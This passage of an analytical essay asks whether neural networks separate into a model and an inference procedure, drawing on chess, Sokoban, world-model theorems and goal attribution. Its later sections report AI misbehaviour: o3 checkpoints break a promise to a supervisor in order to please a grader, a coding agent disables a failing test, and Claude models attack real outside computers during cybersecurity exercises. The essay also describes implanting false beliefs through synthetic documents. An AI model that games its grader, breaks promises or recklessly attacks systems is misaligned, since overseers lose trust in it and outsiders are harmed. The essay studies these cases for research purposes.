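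But the side effect can be partly separated from the new belief. Nutter and colleagues trained the same kind of update on a version of the network that hadn't yet learned to be a chat assistant, then added the change in weights to the finished version. With false facts, this installed the beliefs slightly less strongly (82 rather than 93 on a scale of 100) but avoided 73% of the drift on made-up entities. In the experiments with hidden habits, putting a marker at the start of each training document cut the network's belief in made-up entities from 59% to 28%. Slocum and colleagues had used such a marker, so credulity probably explains less of their results.

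Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, changed the procedure on purpose. They trained the network Qwen3-8B on documents about up to ten thousand false facts, always with the relevant fact in a labelled slot in the prompt. They then filled the slot with false facts that weren't in the training data. By "believe" they mean only that the network acts as if a fact were true, and they didn't count answers that mentioned the slot as the source. On simple questions, the network believed the new facts 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on ten thousand. Before training, the network often went along with a fact in the prompt too, but it nearly always gave the prompt as its source.

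Training a network on documents about one false fact is meant to change the model m in I(m, x). Here the false fact is in the input x, and training has changed how the inference procedure I uses it. For most kinds of fact, this network still drew causal conclusions and made estimates from the new fact nearly as often as networks trained on documents about it. We therefore can't tell from how far a belief spreads whether it is in the model. Challenging the network gave a better indication. When a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up facts from the prompt more readily than the other networks gave up facts from their training.

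## Whether game-playing networks contain a model and a search

When researchers edit a language model, they often can't tell whether they have changed a fact or the way the network uses facts. Games make the distinction easier to study. Researchers know the rules of chess and several ways to search for a good move, so it is fairly clear what a model and an inference procedure would look like inside a network that plays chess.

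In a conventional chess program, the division is written into the code. One part contains the rules, another scores positions, and a search routine applies the rules repeatedly to try out moves and replies. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking two turns ahead means considering 900 positions, and looking four ahead means 810,000. A neural network that picks a move in a single pass has no such routine. Training may have turned the results of search into stored responses, as compilation does, or the network's layers may carry out a small search.

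### Chess without a search routine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict the results of a search. They used a leading chess engine, Stockfish 16, to analyze positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move, and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The largest network had 270 million weights. To play a game, an ordinary program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

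In fast games on Lichess, this network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans and a rating of 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

The network can't be a table of positions. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, and even a list of the training answers wouldn't fit in the network. Each answer is one of 128 levels, or 7 bits, so the list would take about 107 billion bits without the positions. The network's 270 million weights, at 32 bits each, hold fewer than 9 billion bits. Anyone who describes the network as a large model would therefore have to say that it stores patterns, such as arrangements in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. That description is still a serious alternative to describing the network as a few rules and a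 search.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared smaller networks that had the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The network with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles and the one with 16 solved 81.3%, but 32 layers were no better. The improvement is weak evidence for a search. A search needs several steps, so it would benefit from more layers, but recognising complicated patterns can also take several layers.

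What we count as the player also matters. The network doesn't need to work out which moves are legal, because the program around it lists them. When several moves seemed certain to win, the network tended to switch between plans instead of finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues had the program use Stockfish to choose among them. In another version, the network scored positions instead of moves, so the program had to try each legal move and have the network score the result, which is an explicit search one move deep. This version was weaker, but mostly because it had less training data. Moving one step of search from the program into the network seems to have made little difference to how well the player chose moves.

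### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internals of a different network, the one used by the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines its network with an explicit search, but they studied the network alone. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see whether a square matters before any piece has moved there.

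Players can choose many moves without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its internal state for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

To test this, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the internal state of one square at a time from the altered run into the original run. In layer 10, copying the state of the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the square they had changed and the first move's destination,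 lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found a part of the network that often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They blocked this route by setting one of about 1.5 million similar numbers to zero. In over a tenth of the puzzles, this cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5. A simple classifier could also predict the third move's destination from Leela's internal states with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a classifier trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

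These experiments are mainly about computation, since they alter temporary states. Another result comes closer to showing stored content. Of the network's 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares, 78 link squares the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. The researchers blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would be standing there. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. The network seems to apply what it stores about how a rook moves to a rook on a square it hasn't reached yet, and probably to rooks on their current squares too. If so, the content has more than one use, which favours describing the division as a fact. But Leela's engineers supplied some of this content, since the input for each square already indicates which other squares some piece could reach from it in one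 move.

Stored patterns could explain part of this. A strong player might recognise at a glance a knight sacrifice that lets a rook give mate on h4, and a pattern detector for that sacrifice would also depend on h4. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

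Even when Leela looks ahead, it doesn't always play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have chosen if its later layers had contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't. Leela's look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted toward safer moves. When the researchers changed Leela's internal state so that the opponent's threats counted for less, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

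So the network contains both a look-ahead and a learned preference that can override it. We could count the preference as part of the model if we see it as a stored generalisation that sacrifices usually lose, or as part of the inference procedure if we see it as a rule for weighing candidate moves. The experiment would have the same result either way.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of network called DRC that learned the game by trial and error. Researchers call such training *model-free* because the network has no built-in component for predicting the effects of actions. The version these groups studied most has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps its internal state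 from one move to the next.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal state which way it would next push a box off each square, if at all. These predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the internal state so that the classifiers would output "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, such changes made the network walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

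The network also benefits from extra time. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five moves at the start of a level, the routes they read from its state became more accurate. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six moves of waiting raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network sometimes gained time on its own by walking in circles, and its plans changed 60% faster during these circles. A lookup table would not improve with waiting, but a network that settled slowly on a remembered route would also improve with time.

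The two groups disagreed about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and thought this resembled a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues defined a search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the best. They tentatively concluded that the network didn't do this, because they couldn't find where it stored a value for each plan.

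In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study from the same group, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights. They report that the network keeps its plans in *path channels*, grids with one number for each square of the maze. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Small sets of weights called *kernels* extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles create negative numbers, which the kernels pass back along the route, erasing it. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

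Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Multiplying the kernels by 1.4 allowed the network to stabilise longer routes and solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. A method for extending routes explains this result, whereas memorised routes through small mazes would not.

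Several of the findings about both games still have a second reading:

| Finding | What it seems to concern | Another way to describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's heads for knights, bishops and rooks | Stored content: how pieces move | Instructions for passing information between squares |
| The importance of a future move's square in Leela | Computation: a step in looking ahead | Part of a stored pattern that covers several squares |
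| Gains from waiting in Sokoban | Computation: more steps of planning | Slow recall of a stored route |
| Numbers in the path channels | Computation: a temporary plan | Estimates of how good each push would be |
| Kernels that extend routes | Stored content: where a push moves a box | A step in the planning method |

The experiments count against some of these alternatives. Slow recall, for example, fits badly with the result on the 40 × 40 level. But the kernels are hard to classify even though we know what they do. A kernel that shifts a number one square to the right encodes the fact that a push to the right moves a box one square, and Taufeeque and colleagues count it as part of a learned model of the game. The network also extends its plan by applying this kernel. A conventional program would have a rule about boxes and a separate loop to apply it, but in this network the same weights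 encode the rule and apply it.

Davies's revision test gives a more definite result. If the rules changed so that each push moved a box two squares, an engineer could update a conventional program by changing one rule. In the network, the engineer would have to change the kernels that extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, for every direction and in several channels. The network therefore stores the rule in many copies, each tied to a particular use.

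### Extracting probabilities from choices

The Sokoban network learned part of a model of the game although nobody gave it one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions any sufficiently capable agent must learn a model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that the term *world model* now refers to many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it for a good approximation to the probability of reaching one state from another after a given action.

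Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and is given its goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem applies however the agent was built or trained.

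From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which option it takes. Suppose a robot has a button that works 70% of the time. We ask it to step left or right and then press the button ten times. If it steps left, it succeeds if the button works at most r times. If it steps right, it succeeds if the button works more than r times. The best choice depends on r:

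| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An observer who didn't know how reliable the button was could estimate it from where the robot switches. A robot that always chooses best switches between r = 6 and r = 7 only if the button works between about 64% and 74% of the time. More presses would narrow this range. A less competent robot might switch too early or too late, which is why the bound includes δ.

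If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 100 and 0.007 for n = 10,000. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound for n = 100 is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing useful about the event. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needn't learn any of these probabilities if it only has to achieve goals in the next step. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

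### A model in the choices or a part of the network

The theorem also applies to an agent that works by lookup. For the button, the robot could use a table of eleven first steps, one for each r from 0 to 10, with seven entries of "right" followed by four of "left". The table doesn't contain the figure of 70%, but we can estimate it from where the entries change.

The theorem therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from a system's behaviour, but not that the model is a separate part of the system. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The result still supports the realist in one respect, because the estimates are invariant: every decomposition that reproduces the choices gives the same ones. But this invariance doesn't favour one decomposition over another, and the estimates describe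 the world outside the agent. Richens and colleagues didn't set out to recover whatever picture of the world the agent itself works from.

The argument also depends on the agent being competent. Partial examinations could distinguish between two models of a disease only if the inference procedure was Bayes' rule. Similarly, the robot's switch from right to left reveals how reliable the button is only if the robot is good at choosing the more likely option.

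Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict the next tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a list. They find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They weren't replying to Richens and colleagues, and their own definition of a world model, which requires looking inside the network, covers the state of the world rather than the effects of actions. But their example shows why many people wouldn't accept the robot's table as a model.

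Davies's revision test can distinguish the table from a stored figure, so the dispute is not only about a word, even though the two views agree about every entry in the table. If the button wears out and works only half the time, the best choice switches between r = 4 and r = 5, so two of the eleven entries have to change. A robot that calculated its choices from a stored figure would need only one correction, which would also apply to questions about twenty or a hundred presses.

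Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that make random choices and to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, provided δ is less than a half. Even an agent to which every state looks the same can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by choosing its first step carefully and then acting at random. It has to know the relevant probability and enough arithmetic to decide which option is likelier, but it needs no plan for getting anywhere, and it can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

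Cifuentes notes two ways the result could fail. If the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the hidden state of the world, a perfect agent may not need to know how the world works. And acting at random is good enough only because the agent has unlimited time, so the theorem might be false for agents that also have to be quick.

The theorem doesn't cover single games of chess or Sokoban either. Captured pieces don't return to the board and a box in a corner stays there, so a player can't get from every state to every other. Researchers also can't give Leela a new goal, such as losing a rook and then winning it back, so they can't ask it the either-or questions the proof relies on. They still have to look inside these networks to find out whether they contain a model.

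## What an undecided division would mean for attributing goals

An observer could work out how reliable the robot's button was because the observer already knew the robot's goal. With most AI systems, nobody knows the goal for certain. A system's choice depends on its beliefs, its goal and how it combines the two, but an observer sees only the choice. A goal is stored content about the task, so in a decomposition it belongs to the model, and the method of pursuing it belongs to the inference procedure. If nothing determines where the model ends and the inference procedure begins, the goal may be undetermined too.

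The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer goals from behaviour. Suppose someone walks to a café that has closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Someone else does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something on the hundredth. An algorithm that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time, and a slightly mistaken account of the real goal could predict them less accurately. AI systems pose the same problem. A software agent that requests a deleted file may want the file and wrongly believe that it exists, or it may want the error message.

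### A system that always picks A

Suppose a system always picks option A over option B. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description | Value of A | Value of B | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximiser that values A | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value |
| A minimiser that values B | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value |
| A fixed rule with no goal | 0 | 0 | Picks A regardless |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the choice of goal is completely open. They were writing about human preferences, but the proof works for any system. A *policy* π specifies what the system does in each situation. A *reward function* R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much the system values it. A *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (p,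 R) fits the system if

p(R) = π.

This has the same form as I(m, x) = f(x), with the reward function as the model and the planner as the inference procedure. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner p that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy π. A system that always picks A could therefore have the goal of picking B, or any other goal, if its planner is bad enough.

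More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if we know what the system would do in every situation. Other ambiguities about goals are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, so it makes no practical difference. Two goals may have the same best actions in one environment and different ones in another, but we can tell them apart by watching the system in both, provided it always acts optimally. If we don't know how well it plans, that method fails too.

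### Is the simplest pair the right one?

People usually reject far-fetched explanations because they are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether the simplest pair that fits would match our judgements about the system's goals and where it makes mistakes. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

However, some absurd pairs are very simple. One has a planner that always returns π and a reward function that gives 0 for everything. Another has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Adding a few lines to a program for π produces either pair. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the program for π, because applying the planner to the reward function gives π.

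Suppose the shortest program for π is a million bits long, and each of these conversions takes 100 bits. Then every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits, and the absurd pairs take at most 1,000,100. The intended pair can be at most 200 bits shorter than the absurd ones, and it may be much longer.

Simplicity also fails to separate a goal from its exact opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before applying p. Then

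−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

We can describe a chess system as having the goal of winning and choosing good moves, or as having the goal of losing and choosing the moves that serve that goal worst. The second description is longer by only a couple of minus signs, which reverse the goal and the way the system chooses moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious each mistake is. People disagree about this, and the same person's answers can change with the order of the questions, so the policy alone probably doesn't contain the information. For example, if an AI coding system disables a failing test instead of fixing the bug, its policy includes that action, but someone still has to decide whether it was a bad attempt to write working code or a good attempt to pass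 the test.

Their arguments for this conjecture are weaker than the proof. They show that the intended pair is complicated, but it could still be the simplest way to produce the system's behaviour. A conventional chess program consists of the rules, a score for winning and a search, and this may well be the shortest program that plays as it does. The absurd pairs would then have to include the whole program and would be slightly longer. Physicists could similarly put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions, leaving nothing for the laws to explain, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt the usual division. Still, a difference of a few lines could disappear in another programming language, just like the difference between Jones's and Brown's rules for the dots. And for a trained network, nobody knows whether the shortest description includes a goal.

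### Assumptions, internals and training history

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, if we assume that a chess system usually chooses moves that serve its goal, we can reject the description in which it wants to lose. We can't deduce such assumptions from behaviour alone.

A wrong assumption about the planner can lead us to attribute the wrong goal. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an algorithm that assumes she plans almost optimally is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. An algorithm that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of this. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works out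 how far behaviour can depart from several standard assumptions before those assumptions lead to faulty conclusions about the reward. Even a correct assumption leaves some ambiguity, because different rewards can lead to the same optimal policy.

Choosing assumptions is harder for AI systems than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, but we have no such list for language models. We are often unsure of both their beliefs and their goals, and there may be no fact about which of several equally predictive attributions is correct.

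Researchers can also look for evidence the theorem doesn't take into account. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts two philosophers' approaches to working out what someone believes and wants. Donald Davidson started from the person's behaviour, and David Lewis from all the physical facts about the person. For a neural network, Lewis's approach would include its weights, its internal activity and its history.

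If engineers find the number that our system stores as the value of B, they can distinguish all three descriptions by editing it. If they set it to 2, the maximiser switches to B, but the minimiser and the fixed rule still pick A. If they set it to −2, only the minimiser switches.

But the difference between the maximiser and the minimiser depends on whether the engineers call the number a reward or a cost, and an alignment map that includes a minus sign turns one description into the other. If the system uses the number only to choose, these seem to be the same description in two notations. If it also works harder for options with higher numbers, or reports that it likes them, we have a reason to treat high numbers as good. The fixed rule is different, because changing the sign doesn't help it explain why editing the number changes the choice.

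Internal evidence can also help to distinguish poor planning from false beliefs. An agent that goes to the wrong place may be pursuing its goal competently but be mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges agents' behaviour against their internal beliefs as well as the facts.

Training history also provides evidence about a system's goals, since engineers usually know what they rewarded. But the system may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action,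 but a trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. A record of rewards therefore makes some goals more plausible than others but doesn't identify which one the system learned.

### Ten hours of expected loss

Suppose an AI agent could take a shortcut that saves 8 hours of work but might delete a customer's files. It declines. It may think the deletion has a probability of 0.1 and would be as bad as losing 100 hours, or it may think the probability is 0.5 and the loss 20. The expected loss is 10 hours either way. On both readings, the agent refuses any such shortcut that saves less than 10 hours and takes any that saves more. Its choices reveal only the product of the probability p and the loss L:

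pL = 10.

Now someone tells the agent that the shortcut is certain to delete the files, and offers one that saves 50 hours.

| Offer | If p was 0.1 and L is 100 | If p was 0.5 and L is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Save 8 hours, deletion uncertain | 8 − 10 = −2, so it refuses | 8 − 10 = −2, so it refuses |
| Save 50 hours, deletion certain | 50 − 100 = −50, so it refuses | 50 − 20 = 30, so it accepts |

Two decompositions that gave the same predictions for every earlier choice now give different ones, because the experimenter changed the belief but not the goal. The experimenter can find L by varying the offer while the deletion remains certain, and then calculate p as 10/L.

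This works only if the warning changes nothing else. An agent that refuses the 50 hours may always have valued the files at 100, or the warning may have persuaded it that the files matter more than it had thought. An agent that accepts may not believe the warning, since 50 is far more than the expected loss of 10.

Other decompositions predict the same choices in every experiment. The agent might store the square of each probability and take the square root before multiplying by the loss. Instead of 0.1 for deletion and 0.9 for no deletion, it would store 0.01 and 0.81. These numbers don't add up to 1, as probabilities must, but they lead to the same choices. *Representation theorems and realism about degrees of belief* (2000) argues more generally that, unless we assume an agent maximises expected value, preferences that fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the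 laws of probability. A realist doesn't have to call one of these descriptions false. *Realism and representations in decision theory* tries to specify when two such descriptions mean the same thing, and defends a "structural" realism that doesn't require taking sides over every difference between them.

An observer who knows both the goal and the planner can still fail to predict a choice in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has the exact success rate of each. Treatment 0 succeeds for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Two theories of how the treatments interact with blood pressure fit all the observations equally well. If every patient also takes a drug that improves blood pressure, the success rates become 20% and 80% under one theory,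 so the system should choose treatment 1. Under the other, they become 80% and 40%, so it should choose treatment 0. An observer can't tell from the system's earlier choices which theory it relies on. Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out a choice in a new situation. Roughly, this is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old data.

Researchers can also vary the stakes without changing the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas, including kidney disease screening. They asked for 16 outputs per case, including probability estimates and decisions with different payoffs. In separate prompts, they might tell the model to act if the probability is above 20%, tell it that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that wins four points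 or loses one. All three imply the same threshold, because 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2.

Smolin and Wilder used one number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, to predict outputs they had held back. For the most capable language models, most of these predictions were correct. This also worked for kinds of decision they hadn't used to fit their predictions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet than to make an equivalent decision. We could attribute this difference to their goals, if they dislike losing bets, or to a fault in how they combine beliefs with payoffs.

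Smolin and Wilder had to restrict how the number could affect the outputs, because a complicated enough rule could extract any behaviour from a single number. With that restriction, their successful predictions are good evidence that it is useful to describe these systems as having beliefs. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all of this and still deny that language models have beliefs.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

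During training, an automated *grader* scores a system's outputs. A system that wants a high score behaves just like one that wants to help its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues tried to tell the two kinds of system apart by changing what a system believes about its grader. Experimenters who spoil a rat's food do the reverse, changing what the rat wants in order to find out what it knows.

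They used copies of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at four points, or *checkpoints*, in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. To change the copies' beliefs, they trained them on documents written as if certain claims were true, much as Slocum and colleagues did with the baking temperature.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work. In a preliminary experiment, researchers took a network trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The network concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. An observer who saw only the change of style might have thought that the network wanted to please the EU.

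Højmark and colleagues therefore tested pairs of authorities with conflicting preferences. For example, they trained one copy of the system on documents saying that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. The gap in how often the two copies use single quotation marks shows which authority's preference the system follows. Testing all six pairs of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) on three features of coding style, in both directions, required 36 trained copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

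They also tested honesty by making the system promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table gives the share of trials in which the system broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

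Switching the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

The method also worked fairly well on networks whose goals the researchers had trained in. They trained three versions of another language model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, it wrongly favoured the grader by a small margin for the version trained to please users, perhaps because the original network already leaned toward the grader.

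All of this assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't broadly compare the networks on unrelated prompts before and after training on the documents. One reason to doubt the assumption is that, at the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much less common than before, possibly because both drew attention to honesty. Another is that Nutter and colleagues had found that training on false documents can make a network more credulous in general, and Højmark and colleagues left out the marker that reduces this effect.

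But a side effect that both copies share can't explain the gap between them. The documents about the grader might still have been more convincing than those about the leadership, which would bias the gap at any one checkpoint. That would less easily explain why the gap grew during training, since the documents stayed the same. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, and found that neither this nor several other alternatives adequately accounted for the change. The evidence that this training run made o3 more sensitive to its beliefs about graders is therefore fairly strong, though it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

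It is less clear what goal to attribute to the late checkpoint. Its goal may be the grader's approval for its own sake. Approval may instead be a means of protecting some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to the model. Or the goal may be to do each task properly, with the grader treated as the best authority on what that means. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover the first two possibilities.

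### What each view makes of the result

A realist would say that we don't yet have enough evidence to choose between these goals. Better experiments might supply it, just as certainty about the deleted files separated a loss of 100 from a loss of 20. If the system wants approval only as a means, it should lose interest in graders that can no longer affect it. The search matters in practice because, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself but carry different risks. But the realist risks assuming that there must be one goal to find. Leela has both a look-ahead and a preference for safe moves that can override it, and a language model could easily contain many partial goals and fixed rules.

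A conventionalist can keep the figures of 87% and 9% and drop the claim that one goal is the true one. Some forecasts don't need a goal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses how common each behaviour already is, and how much more reward than average it earns, to predict how it will change in further training. The predicted gains in reward, which used a single constant fitted on one run, had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

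But the conventionalist can't treat every pair of rival goals as two notations for the same goal. That is reasonable for the squared probabilities, which never lead to a different choice, but the two readings of the careful agent predict different answers to the offer of 50 hours.

On the intermediate view, we should attribute a goal only relative to a stated set of interventions. For example, we could say that o3's late checkpoint sides with the grader on these coding tasks when researchers use documents to change its beliefs about authorities. That attribution is well supported, but we can't infer from it how the checkpoint would behave on a research project lasting several weeks. Højmark and colleagues come close to the intermediate view, since they treat reward-seeking as something a system does on a given kind of input and not as a trait it has or lacks.

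### Forecasts that depend on the goal

Suppose developers respond to the broken promises by rewarding the late checkpoint for keeping its promises. If the checkpoint seeks the grader's approval, it may learn only that graders now reward honesty in tests like this one, and it may go on breaking promises elsewhere. If it breaks promises because it cares too much about finishing tasks, and the training weakens that concern, it should become more honest in other situations too. Both readings predict the same improvement during training.

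A forecast based on existing behaviour can't settle this if the behaviour is the same in both cases. It also has no data on behaviour that has never appeared, and people attribute goals partly to predict behaviour they haven't seen yet. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait that none of the available actions display can't become more or less common, however well it would correlate with reward.

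The same problem arises when a system gains new abilities. Suppose it gains access to the records where its grader stores scores. If we describe the system as seeking high scores, we can predict that it may change the stored scores, but if we describe it as following fixed rules for writing code, we have no basis for predicting what it will do with the records.

Suppose the careful agent could build a tool that shows in advance whether a shortcut will delete the files. It could then take the shortcut when it is safe, saving 8 hours, and decline it otherwise. The tool is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 hours per shortcut if the agent thinks the probability of deletion is 0.1, but only 0.5 × 8 = 4 hours if it thinks the probability is 0.5. So if the tool takes 5 hours to build and there is only one shortcut to check, the agent will build it on the 0.1 reading but not on the 0.5 reading, although both readings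 fit every choice it has made so far.

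## What an undecided division would mean for alignment audits

An *alignment audit* investigates whether an AI system has aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend. People usually commission one to help them make a decision, such as whether to release the system or how to retrain it. If the system has done harm, they want to know whether it misunderstood its situation or cared too little about the consequences. Auditors may have no answer to give if nothing settles how the system divides into a model and an inference procedure. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published an answer to this question and withdrew it about six weeks later.

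### A false belief or too little care

In four incidents during cybersecurity exercises, versions of Claude gained access to real computers belonging to outsiders. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) treated the incidents it covered as closer to operational failures. Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

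In September Anthropic took this back in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, conceding that it had relied on what Claude said it believed. It now blames *biased reasoning*, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The two accounts imply faults in different parts of the system. The belief that the computers were simulated was an intermediate result that Claude reached during the run. Biased reasoning would be a fault in the inference procedure that produced this belief, while recklessness would be a fault in the model, if a system's goals belong there. As with the agent that wouldn't risk a customer's files, a single choice isn't enough to tell whether Claude thought harm was unlikely or cared little about it.

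Anthropic's researchers therefore took the records of the runs up to a chosen point, changed the evidence in them and let the same system continue from there. If Claude attacked outside computers only because it thought they were simulated, signs that they were real should have stopped it.

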